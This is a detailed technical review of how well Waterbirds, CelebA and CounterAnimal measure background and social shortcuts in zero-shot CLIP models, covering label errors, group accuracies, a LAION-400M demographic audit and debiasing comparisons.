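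As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads and reported the best of five tries. This raised ViT-L/14 to 57.7%, so about 10 of the 25 points it gained from removing location heads may be unrelated to location. Taking the best of five raises the control's score, though, and a random set may well include a location head. Removing location heads from ViT-H/14, the largest model, gained only 6 points. Some heads may encode both the bird and the scene, so removing them would also remove information about the bird. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) allows for such mixed heads when it sorts CLIP's heads on Waterbirds.

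Balasubramanian and colleagues give the clearest result because they report accuracy for all four groups. Their intervention raised accuracy from 50.7% to 74.6% for waterbirds on land and from 53.4% to 74.4% for landbirds on water. It lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. The gap within each class shrank from 41 points to 7 for waterbirds and 11 for landbirds. Replacing components with their averages leaves the average margin roughly unchanged, so a shifted threshold can't explain these results.

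Zaazou and Thomas retrained the encoder instead. They pasted each cut-out bird onto many random scenes and averaged the resulting vectors, so that the differences between scenes mostly cancelled. Then they trained the encoder to give the same bird that average vector on any new background. The birds and scenes came from CUB and Places, which also supplied the images for Waterbirds, so some of the gain may reflect practice on this kind of composite. A comparison with a classifier fitted on top of the encoder suggests this, because ordinary supervised training on the same composites already reached 82.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the original encoder and 92.1% for the retrained one.

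These experiments all support the claim that the scene affects CLIP's answer. They provide less evidence about how CLIP learned to associate water with waterbirds, because none of them measures how often the two appear together in the pretraining data.

### Problems with the images and labels

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes Waterbirds as a synthetic benchmark, and the composites do look like collages, with hard-edged birds that cast no shadows or reflections. These artifacts can't by themselves create a within-class accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds, because the birds are cut-outs on both. They could widen an existing gap, because a model that has trouble recognizing the bird is more likely to rely on the background.

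Waterbirds also uses a narrow range of backgrounds. Photographs of gulls on land usually show a beach, a car park or a rubbish tip, and rarely a bamboo forest. CLIP might recognize gulls well in those common settings and still fail when the background is a bamboo forest. Web photographs of landbirds also show them against sky, snow, lawns and garden feeders, none of which Waterbirds tests.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 model on the rebuilt dataset, which has no stray birds in its scenes, and it scored 50.7% before any correction. On the original images, Gandelsman and colleagues got 45.6% and Zaazou and Thomas got 51.3% with encoders of the same size. The weights and prompts may differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that stray birds were a major cause of the low scores.

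Some of the class labels in Waterbirds appear to be wrong. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as "water", although all three live on land and none is among the waterbirds that *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists. All three names contain the letters "tern", so a likely cause is a script that searched the species names for terns.

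CUB has about 29 test images per species, so if the released dataset carries these labels, they affect roughly 87 of the 1,284 test waterbirds, or 7%. A zero-shot model that recognised every bird correctly would then score about 93% on waterbirds on land. A classifier trained on the split has an advantage because it can learn from the training images that towhees count as waterbirds. But the mistake can't explain the gaps, because these birds make up about 7% of each waterbird group and so can add at most about 7 points to the gap for waterbirds. That gap is at least 18 points for every model in the first table except CLIPpy.

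CUB also has errors in its species labels. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used corrected labels and dropped 133 of the 5,794 test images because the bird belonged to none of the 200 species. Most such errors probably don't matter for Waterbirds, because a gull labeled as the wrong species of gull still counts as a waterbird.

The labeling rule is poorly suited to a model that relies on the ordinary meaning of words. It classes kingfishers and waterthrushes as landbirds, although they live along streams and the name "waterthrush" contains "water". A trained classifier can learn the rule from labeled examples, but zero-shot CLIP has only the two class names to work from.

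*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) criticises Waterbirds and CelebA as too simple because they have only two classes, two groups in each class, and a shortcut that networks learn very early in training. The criticism about early learning doesn't apply to zero-shot models, but the criticisms about the number of classes and groups do, since people ordinarily use CLIP with many classes and backgrounds at once.

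### How Waterbirds fares at its original job

Waterbirds is a good benchmark for classifiers trained on its own split. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined eight benchmarks and 22 methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. They first noted that methods rank differently on different benchmarks. In earlier published results, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in contexts such as grass, water and dim light.

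They proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **Failure of ordinary training.** A model trained to minimise average error should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. They measured this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. Here they used the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
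- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

To say which benchmarks are similar, they needed a measure of how much the shortcut adds to the difficulty of a task. They trained the same base network twice on each benchmark, once in the ordinary way (ERM, empirical risk minimisation) and once giving more weight to images from small groups (RW, reweighted). The statistic compares how probable each model finds the correct labels $Y$ of the test images $X$ in the worst group (WG):

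$$K = \log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A high $K$ means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. For each benchmark, Bell and colleagues checked whether its agreement with the other benchmarks weakened as the difference in $K$ grew. A steeper decline gave a higher score for convergent validity. The table shows some of the results.

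| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (ImageNet objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

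Waterbirds and CelebA met all three requirements, and ImageNetBG met none. The line between passing and failing is partly a matter of judgement. Bell and colleagues accept a 2.96-point spread across methods for a test set of animals and plants that they built themselves, but reject a 2.16-point spread for ImageNetBG. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, regardless of its statistics, because its binary gender label could reinforce harmful views about gender.

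They tested $K$ by altering the datasets. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation in the training data and fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds. It also rose when they added noise to the birds, which supports the worry that hard-to-recognize cut-outs exaggerate the effect of the background.

Citybirds is the most informative row for zero-shot models. Bell and colleagues made it with the Waterbirds scripts but replaced the water and forest backgrounds with streets and farmland. It has the same $K$ and the same convergent validity as Waterbirds. A classifier evidently learns whichever shortcut is in its training split, whether or not that shortcut is common in web photographs. Waterbirds' good scores therefore give no evidence about whether its correlation exists on the web.

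### Which requirements apply to zero-shot CLIP

The first requirement has to change for zero-shot CLIP, which has no ordinary training run on the benchmark that could fail. The nearest equivalent is a difference between groups in the pretrained model. The requirement should be a within-class gap in both classes, which Waterbirds has. The spread across all four groups is the wrong measure because it can be large even when a model ignores the background. The invented model with an offset and no background effect scores 38%, 38%, 99% and 99%. Its spread is about 30 points, more than twice the value for Waterbirds in the table.

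The need for discriminative power still applies to CLIP, since a benchmark that gives every model the same score is useless for comparing them. Waterbirds scores do differ, but they also change with the wording of the prompt. A spread across models or methods is therefore meaningful only if it is larger than the spread across reasonable prompts.

The idea of convergent validity applies to CLIP, but the statistic $K$ does not, because it requires two models trained on the benchmark's own split and its value depends on the base network. Bell and colleagues decline to compare values of $K$ between an image network and a language model. For CLIP, the relevant check is whether models and methods that do well on Waterbirds also do well on real photographs with unusual backgrounds.

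Zaazou and Thomas provide some evidence that reducing the background effect on composites can help with real pictures. Their retraining raised SigLIP 2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 56.7% on natural photographs of bramblings and bulbuls from CounterAnimal. On cars and trucks from NICO++, it raised another CLIP model's score from 56.5% to 63.1%, after training on cut-out vehicles that included no trucks.

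Waterbirds doesn't always test a correlation found in web images. In another experiment, the encoder trained to map each of the two bird classes to an arbitrary vector still reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on a synthetic test. On real photographs, worst-group accuracy fell as low as 11.7%.

Citybirds, which puts the Waterbirds birds in front of streets and farms, could help determine where CLIP's background effect comes from. If CLIP learned from the web that waterbirds go with water, its within-class gap should be much larger on Waterbirds than on Citybirds. Similar gaps on both would suggest that CLIP has difficulty with pasted birds in general.

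## Does CelebA test the social shortcuts CLIP learned?

CelebA became a shortcut benchmark because classifiers trained on it do badly on blond men. Zero-shot CLIP may not have the same problem. Most papers report only CLIP's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, without naming the group.

### Zero-shot results on CelebA

Ye and colleagues tested five models without any correction:

| Model | CelebA average | CelebA worst group | Waterbirds worst group |
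|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 78.3% | 68.9% | 27.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 80.5% | 74.0% | 27.6% |
| ALIGN | 82.4% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| AltCLIP | 82.9% | 80.2% | 37.2% |

All five models do far better on their worst CelebA group than on their worst Waterbirds group. Their worst-group accuracy on CelebA is also higher than the 41.1% of the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on the CelebA split.

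The models' most common mistake is calling people blond whom CelebA labels not blond. For ViT-L/14, an average of 80.5% means about 3,890 mistakes on the 19,962 test images. No group scores below 74.0%, so the model got at most 26% of the 2,660 blond people wrong, or about 690. The remaining mistakes, at least 3,200 or so, must be people labeled not blond whom the model called blond. The same arithmetic gives at least 2,800 such mistakes for every model in the table, which is more than the number of blond people in the test set. The cause is either a class offset or that the models count some light brown hair as blond when CelebA's annotators did not.

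A model with this tendency should do well on blond people, so its worst group may well be non-blond men or non-blond women. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the worst group is almost certainly not blond men, because no whole number of correct answers on the 180 blond men gives its worst-group accuracy of 75.2%.

Hosseini and colleagues report accuracy for all four groups, but for the multimodal language model Qwen2-VL rather than CLIP. When asked whether the person in the image had blond hair, Qwen2-VL was right for 96.6% of blond men, 98.3% of blond women, 81.7% of non-blond men and 74.8% of non-blond women. Weighted by the official group sizes, its average accuracy is 80.5%, the same as for CLIP's ViT-L/14, and the two models' worst-group accuracies are within a point of each other. CLIP's errors may therefore follow the same pattern.

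The 1.7-point gap between blond men and blond women is within the sampling error for so few blond men. The 6.9-point gap between men and women who are not blond is far too large to be chance. Qwen2-VL classifies more of these women as blond, which is consistent with a gender shortcut. But the same gap would appear if the women labeled not blond had lighter hair on average, for instance because more of them had highlights. Hosseini and colleagues do not find the gaps particularly meaningful, partly because people also disagree about the hair color in many of the disputed images.

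The worst group can change with the prompt. When Wu and Cai compared "a photo of a celebrity with blond hair" with a description that ended in "dark hair", ViT-L/14 scored 87.6% on average and 72.8% on the worst group. That group cannot be non-blond women, because a 27.2% error rate among the 9,767 of them would mean 2,657 mistakes, and the model made only about 2,475 in total. It could be blond men, since 131 correct out of 180 is 72.8%.

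Blond men also seem to be the worst group in some results that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues obtained after correcting CLIP's vectors. For ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50, their worst-group accuracies include 78.53%, 79.10%, 80.79%, 81.36% and 81.92%. Each matches a whole number of correct answers out of 177, so their copy of the test set probably had 177 blond men instead of 180. If so, the largest change they found from rewording the gender prompts, from 78.53% to 81.92%, is a difference of six photographs.

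Wu and Cai's comparison also suggests that the well-known CelebA gap comes from training on CelebA, since the gap becomes severe only after that training. The comparison includes an adapter, a small network added to CLIP and trained in the ordinary way on each benchmark. On CelebA, the adapter raised average accuracy to 94.2% but cut worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 36.7%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 78.4%. Some of the worst-group loss on CelebA is probably a class offset, because only 15% of the training images show blond people.

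### The link between blond hair and women

Women make up 94% of the blond people in CelebA because of which celebrities its makers collected and how annotators labeled their hair. Zero-shot CLIP never trained on those labels. Researchers also change the correlation between hair color and gender to suit their experiments. *HSFM* (2026), for example, includes a version with 5,000 blond women, 5,000 men who are not blond and 100 people in each of the other two groups. In that version, men make up 98% of the people who are not blond, compared with 48% in the original training set.

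CLIP could have learned a similar link from captions. To find out, someone would need to count how often web images with "blond" in the caption show women. The audit of LAION-400M described below labels the gender of the people in each image, so its labels could be used for this count, but its main results do not cover hair color.

Such a count would have to account for gendered wording. English writers have traditionally used "blonde" for women and "blond" for men, and "a brunette" nearly always means a woman. Zero-shot prompts also contain these words. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, which tests 194 models, uses "blonde" in its descriptions of one class and includes "a photo of a brunette person" in its descriptions of the other. A gender association in the text encoder could therefore affect the scores for both classes.

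Even in classifiers trained on CelebA, the correlation between the "blond" and "male" labels may not be the whole explanation. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 classifiers and measured how much the image regions behind the "blond" prediction overlapped with those behind the "male" prediction. They varied the correlation between the labels from −0.5 to −0.1 by changing the mix of training images. The overlap for blond hair did not change significantly, but the overlap for wavy hair fell as its correlation with gender weakened.

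Serianni and colleagues suggest that some unlabeled feature connects blond hair with gender. Earlier work they cite found hidden biases in CelebA involving hair length and the amount of visible hair, so these are plausible candidates. But their measure records only where the important regions are, so the overlap would stay the same if a classifier used different features in the same part of the face.

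The "male" label also correlates strongly with not wearing makeup. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.79 between "male" and "wearing lipstick", and −0.67 between "male" and "heavy makeup". Blond men and blond women therefore tend to differ in makeup as well as gender. If CLIP did worse on blond men, we could not tell from the group accuracies alone which difference was responsible.

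### Errors in CelebA's labels

CelebA's makers say only that a professional labeling company annotated the images. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, asked two people to label the same 1,000 images independently. The two labelers disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about "male" on 23. The 10% disagreement rate on blond hair is larger than either gender gap for Qwen2-VL.

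Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face photographs in CelebA. In 112 pairs, only one copy is labeled "blond", so 7% of the 1,606 duplicate images with that label have a copy without it. The "male" label differs in only 12 pairs.

Errors in the "male" label could still matter a lot because blond men are so rare. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labeled male and judged 4.2% of the labels wrong. At that rate, about 324 of the 7,715 test images labeled male would actually show women. If those women were blond as often as the other women in the test set (20%), about 65 of the 180 "blond men" would be women. A model that scored badly on this group might then be making ordinary mistakes about women's hair.

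The true number may be much lower. Random labeling errors would have produced far more than 12 mismatched pairs among the duplicates, so either the labeling company made the same mistake on both copies, or Wu and colleagues' checkers, who saw only cropped faces, misjudged some of the men. Looking at all 180 images could settle this and would take an afternoon.

Other reports of label errors in CelebA are less specific. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) found errors in 15 of 100 random images checked by hand, but the check covered many attributes, and the paper's main example is a missing "no beard" tag. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which uses the blond-hair task, warns that the labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*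 (2021) lists wrong gender and age labels, wrong identities and repeated images among CelebA's faults, and concludes that many datasets of this kind are unsuitable for evaluating bias.

Even if the labels were applied perfectly, they would limit what CelebA can show. "Not blond" covers black, brown, red and gray hair, as well as people with no hair. "Male" records how someone classified a stranger's appearance, and Park and He note that the documentation has little information about who made that judgment or how they handled ambiguous cases. CelebA can show whether a model treats people who look male to these annotators differently from people who look female, but not how it treats nonbinary people. The hair-color task also does not address race.

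### Gender, race and crime in LAION-400M

Audits of web data can measure social associations more directly. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran a person detector on the 376 million images they could still download. They dropped people who appeared too small to classify, which left about 200 million people in 107.5 million images. They then labeled each person's apparent gender and race with classifiers trained on examples where several multimodal language models agreed on the labels.

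The gender classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on held-out examples. Two people checked a sample of 648 images and found no cases where it had confused men and women, although it sometimes assigned a gender when they thought the image was unclear. The race labels are less certain, because they matched people's judgments only moderately well, about as well as people agreed with each other.

Men make up about 42% of the detected people and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed. Girrbach and colleagues collected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Among these images, the share of men was 57% higher than in the full dataset, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was 206% higher, and the share who looked Black was 51% higher. The shares of people who looked White and East Asian were each 22% lower. Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 33% of those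 for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women.

Many of these captions may be accurate, since news sites publish photographs of real crimes and wars. But a model that learned the association could apply it to a photograph of someone with no connection to crime.

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether CLIP had learned such associations, using 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images with that word in the caption that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with a measure of bias in CLIP models trained on the same dataset. For a word $c$, let $a_W$ be its average cosine similarity to a set of images of women, $a_M$ its average similarity to a set of images of men, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the similarities over both sets together. The measure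 is

$$d(c) = \frac{a_W - a_M}{\sigma}$$

A positive value means that CLIP matches the word more strongly to images of women. A linear fit of $d(c)$ to the share of women explained 71% of the variation between words on test images from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% on two other image sets. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was worse for a second list of words, possibly because it included general adjectives that are often unrelated to people.

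This is much better evidence of a learned association than a CelebA score, because it compares a model with its own training data. But the percentages describe differences between words, so they don't rule out that CLIP exaggerates all the associations or leans towards men overall. Girrbach and colleagues also did not retrain CLIP on altered data, which would directly test cause and effect. Their results on race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

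Someone could add "blond" to the list of words to see how strongly web captions link blond hair with women, and whether CLIP's association is about as strong as we would expect from the captions.

### Faces that differ in one attribute

Photographs from the web differ in many ways at once. If women smile more often than men in a dataset, a model that responds to smiles may look as if it responds to gender. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using artificial faces. It started with 100 faces and made six versions of each, combining two genders with three races (Asian, Black and White). Each version had 30 images that varied in age, smile, lighting or pose, for a total of 18,000 images.

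They used CLIP to score each face's similarity to descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person", with words that psychologists use to study first impressions. From each score they subtracted the face's similarity to a neutral description, "a photo of a person", because even this similarity was higher for some groups than for others.

Age, gender and race all affected the results, but smiling affected them more than age did, and lighting about as much. Images of frowning Black women matched words for competence least closely of any group, and images of smiling Black women matched them most closely. The match also weakened with age for Black and White women but stayed roughly constant for men.

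The age patterns for Black women did not appear in two datasets of real photographs. Hausladen and colleagues think that uncontrolled differences in expression and lighting hid them, but the patterns could also be peculiar to the artificial faces. Six standard summary measures were similar for the artificial and real faces, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers tested only one version of CLIP, so other versions may behave differently.

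CelebA has the same weakness as other collections of real photographs, because blond men and blond women may also differ in expression, lighting and age. Hausladen and colleagues did not vary hair color. Faces that varied independently in hair color and gender would test the supposed CelebA shortcut much better than CelebA does.

### Does correcting hair color correct anything else?

A simple calculation shows why a correction for hair color need not affect occupations. Suppose that CLIP's image vectors for men and women differ along a single direction $g$ of length 1. Let $h$ be the vector for "blond hair" minus the vector for "dark hair", and $o$ the vector for "nurse" minus the vector for "doctor". Gender affects the two decisions through $h \cdot g$ and $o \cdot g$. We can remove the first effect by replacing $h$ with

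$$h' = h - (h \cdot g)\,g$$

Now $h' \cdot g = 0$, so gender no longer affects the choice of hair color. But $o$ has not changed, so gender affects the choice between "nurse" and "doctor" as much as before. Removing $g$ from every image vector would correct both decisions if gender were a single direction. Whether a correction carries over to other decisions therefore depends on what it changes. Wu and Cai's correction involves only the two hair descriptions, so there is no reason to expect it to affect "nurse".

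The closest thing to direct evidence comes from *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), which compares methods across several tasks, as shown in the table below. Most of the methods try to reduce the influence of gender in general. The CelebA column gives the largest difference in accuracy between any two of four groups (younger and older men and women), averaged over the two hair classes. The FACET column gives the average difference between men and women on full-body photographs of people in classes such as nurse and guitarist. The last column measures how far the gender mix of images found by neutral searches departs from the mix in the whole Flickr30K collection. All values are for ViT-L/14, and lower is better.

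| Method | CelebA gap | FACET gap | Search skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.1 | 8.9 | 20.3 |
| SFID | 23.9 | 9.3 | 13.6 |
| FairerCLIP | 24.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| PRISM | 23.9 | 8.1 | – |
| PRISM-mini | 24.2 | 8.6 | – |
| RoboShot | 23.3 | 8.5 | – |
| Orth-Proj | 26.0 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Orth-Cali | 26.1 | 9.2 | 14.3 |
| The paper's own method | 23.6 | 8.3 | 11.8 |

SFID and FairerCLIP reduced the gap on CelebA but not on FACET, which the paper attributes to these two methods' training on photographs of faces. PRISM, RoboShot and the paper's own method reduced both gaps. Across the eight methods, the changes on CelebA and FACET have a correlation of about 0.5, but the sample is small and some of the methods are variants of each other. None of the eight reduced the 25-point CelebA gap by even 2 points, so we can't infer from this comparison what a complete correction would do.

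A method can reduce bias elsewhere without improving results on CelebA. Orth-Proj, which removes gender directions from the text vectors, reduced the skew in searches from 20.3 to 14.1, but the CelebA gap rose slightly. In Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, it reduced the average imbalance between men and women across 34 occupations from the equivalent of an 84:16 split to about 78:22.

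No published test seems to show whether a method aimed only at hair color changes CLIP's associations with occupations, crime or character. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, since Girrbach and colleagues' measure works on any CLIP model that produces vectors for images and words.

A good CelebA score also doesn't guarantee fairness elsewhere. On FACET, the average gap between men and women is about 9 points, but the paper reports a gap of 49.8 points for the worst class. The true value may be half that, because the paper's CelebA figures match its formulas only if each pair of groups was counted twice. Even a 25-point gap would be a serious failure for that class, and a test with only two hair colors could not detect it.

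## What does a benchmark built from CLIP's own errors show?

Waterbirds and CelebA's hair-color task are based on a correlation in a training set. Wang and colleagues instead built CounterAnimal from the mistakes of a pretrained CLIP model. They used ordinary photographs of animals and compared the backgrounds on which that model did best and worst.

### How Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal

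They took animal names from ImageNet's list of classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photos of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife photos. They checked the photos by hand and removed any that were damaged, showed the wrong animal or more than one kind, or showed the animal mostly hidden or too small. Then they gave each background one of 14 labels, such as water, snow, grass, sky or human, and dropped photos whose background was hard to label. Some of the labels overlap, such as "earth", "ground" and "sand".

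Wang and colleagues then used a single CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, to select the backgrounds. The model classified each photo among all 1,000 ImageNet class names, with each name written as "A photo of [class]." They kept a class if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. They put the class's photos with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. The resulting benchmark has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones.

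The main example is the polar bear, which ImageNet lists as "ice bear". The CLIP model used to build the benchmark recognized 97.6% of the bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass, a drop of 26.7 points. These percentages fit 123 correct answers out of 126 and 78 out of 110. *SwordBench* (2026), which compares methods for editing image vectors, counts 125 and 109 photos in its copy. The model clearly does worse on grass, though the drop has a sampling error of about nine points in either direction. The name "ice bear" may also contribute to the drop, since "ice" could match a snowy picture just as "waterbird" could match a lake.

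The overall drop is the average over classes:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{c}\left[\mathrm{Acc}(c,\text{easy}) - \mathrm{Acc}(c,\text{hard})\right]$$

Each term is a within-class gap, so a class offset can't produce the drop by itself.

### Results for other CLIP models

Wang and colleagues chose the groups using one CLIP model's failures, so that model's own drop in accuracy is poor evidence. It is more useful to test whether other CLIP models fail on the same backgrounds.

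| Encoder | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |

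Wang and colleagues tested 27 other CLIP models, and all of them scored 6.6 to 24.2 points lower on the hard groups. Larger models mostly had smaller drops.

The pattern also holds within classes. The ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-2B did worse on the hard background in all 45 classes, and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 did so in 43, with hyenas and king snakes as the exceptions. If the hard backgrounds had been hard only for the selecting model, about half of the classes should have gone the other way. For polar bears, the LAION-2B model dropped 19.7 points and the ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-400M dropped 9.1. (The published row for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 contains a misprint. It gives accuracies of 100% and 93.6% but a drop of 16.4 points.)

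When CLIP misnames an animal on a hard background, it usually still ranks the correct name near the top. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 ranked the correct name first for 56.6% of the hard photos and among its top five for 88.2%. Counting a photo as correct if the right name is in the top five reduces this model's accuracy drop from 16.5 points to 6.5.

Wang and colleagues also tested two multimodal language models that get their visual input from CLIP-style encoders. To save computation, they had these models choose among the 20 names that the selecting model confused most for each class. MiniGPT4's accuracy dropped 8.3 points and LLaVA's dropped 10.0. Most CLIP models dropped more, but these two started from low accuracy. LLaVA fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, losing a quarter of its correct answers, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost about a sixth when choosing among the same 20 names.

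### Comparison with ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues report that models trained on ImageNet are more robust on CounterAnimal. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, OpenAI's CLIP drops 16.5 points and the ImageNet model drops 10.0. But the ImageNet model is also much better on the easy photos (85.0% against 73.1%), perhaps because it trained on exactly these 1,000 classes, and more accurate models tend to drop less. It is fairer to compare models with similar accuracy on the easy groups:

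| ImageNet model | Easy | Hard | CLIP model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% | ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% |

On the hard photos, the ImageNet models' advantage over these CLIP models ranges from nothing to about 5 points. VGG-11, a network from 2014, does about as well as the CLIP model it is compared with. The paper's abstract describes the shortcuts in CounterAnimal as having "limited influence for ImageNet models", which is an overstatement because the 15 ImageNet models in the comparison drop by 7.7 to 20.3 points.

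### CounterAnimal-I

An advantage of a few points could also come from how Wang and colleagues chose the groups. They picked backgrounds where a CLIP model failed, so we would expect CLIP models to do worse than other kinds of model. They acknowledge this bias and made a control set, CounterAnimal-I, to examine it. They built it the same way, but used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to select the backgrounds.

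| Model | Drop on CounterAnimal | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected CounterAnimal) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| Average of the 27 CLIP models that selected neither set | 16.6 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (selected CounterAnimal-I) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
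| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| Average of the 14 ImageNet models that selected neither set | 13.9 | 21.5 |

On CounterAnimal-I, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 loses more accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP with the same encoder. Wang and colleagues take this reversal as confirmation that the two kinds of model learn different shortcuts from different training data.

The numbers support only half of that claim. Choosing backgrounds with an ImageNet model instead of a CLIP model raised the ImageNet models' average drop by almost 8 points, so they evidently have weaknesses that selection with a CLIP model misses. But it lowered CLIP's average drop by only 1 point. If CLIP's shortcuts were largely its own, CLIP should have done much better on backgrounds chosen for an ImageNet model's failures.

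One possible explanation is that the ImageNet models all learned from the same images and so make similar mistakes, while the CLIP models learned from several different datasets. This can't be the full explanation, because the results for two CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the same data as the selecting model, also barely changed (from 20.9 to 20.5 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 17.1 for ViT-L/14). The result for a third, with a ConvNeXt encoder, fell much more, from 23.1 to about 14.

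The hard groups in both sets may also contain photos that are hard for any model. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, found that removing the background from every CounterAnimal photo reduced a ViT-L/14 model's drop only from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

The chosen backgrounds also overlap. Wang and colleagues list them for nine classes in both sets, and the easy background is the same for every class except the whiptail lizard. The hard background is the same only for vultures, iguanas and possibly bulbuls. The paper gives the bulbuls' hard background in CounterAnimal as "tree" in one place and "grass" in another, and it is "grass" in CounterAnimal-I. Wang and colleagues describe the captured shortcuts as very different, which seems too strong, because the easiest background for these nine animals is mostly the same for the CLIP model and the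 ResNet-50.

### How selection exaggerates the drop

A model's accuracy on a group of photos is partly a matter of luck. If $A_b$ is the model's true accuracy on background $b$ and $\varepsilon_b$ is the sampling error from having only a limited number of photos, the measured accuracy is $\hat{A}_b = A_b + \varepsilon_b$. Choosing the highest and lowest measured values tends to pick backgrounds with lucky and unlucky errors, so on average

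$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_b \hat{A}_b - \min_b \hat{A}_b\right] \ge \max_b A_b - \min_b A_b$$

Suppose a class has five backgrounds with 100 photos each, and the model is right half the time on every background. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 5 points. By chance alone, the gap between the best and worst background would average about 12 points, and about 95% of such classes would pass the 5-point rule. But the selecting model's accuracy dropped by at least 10 points in every class that Wang and colleagues kept, and by 30 points on average, so chance explains only part of the drop.

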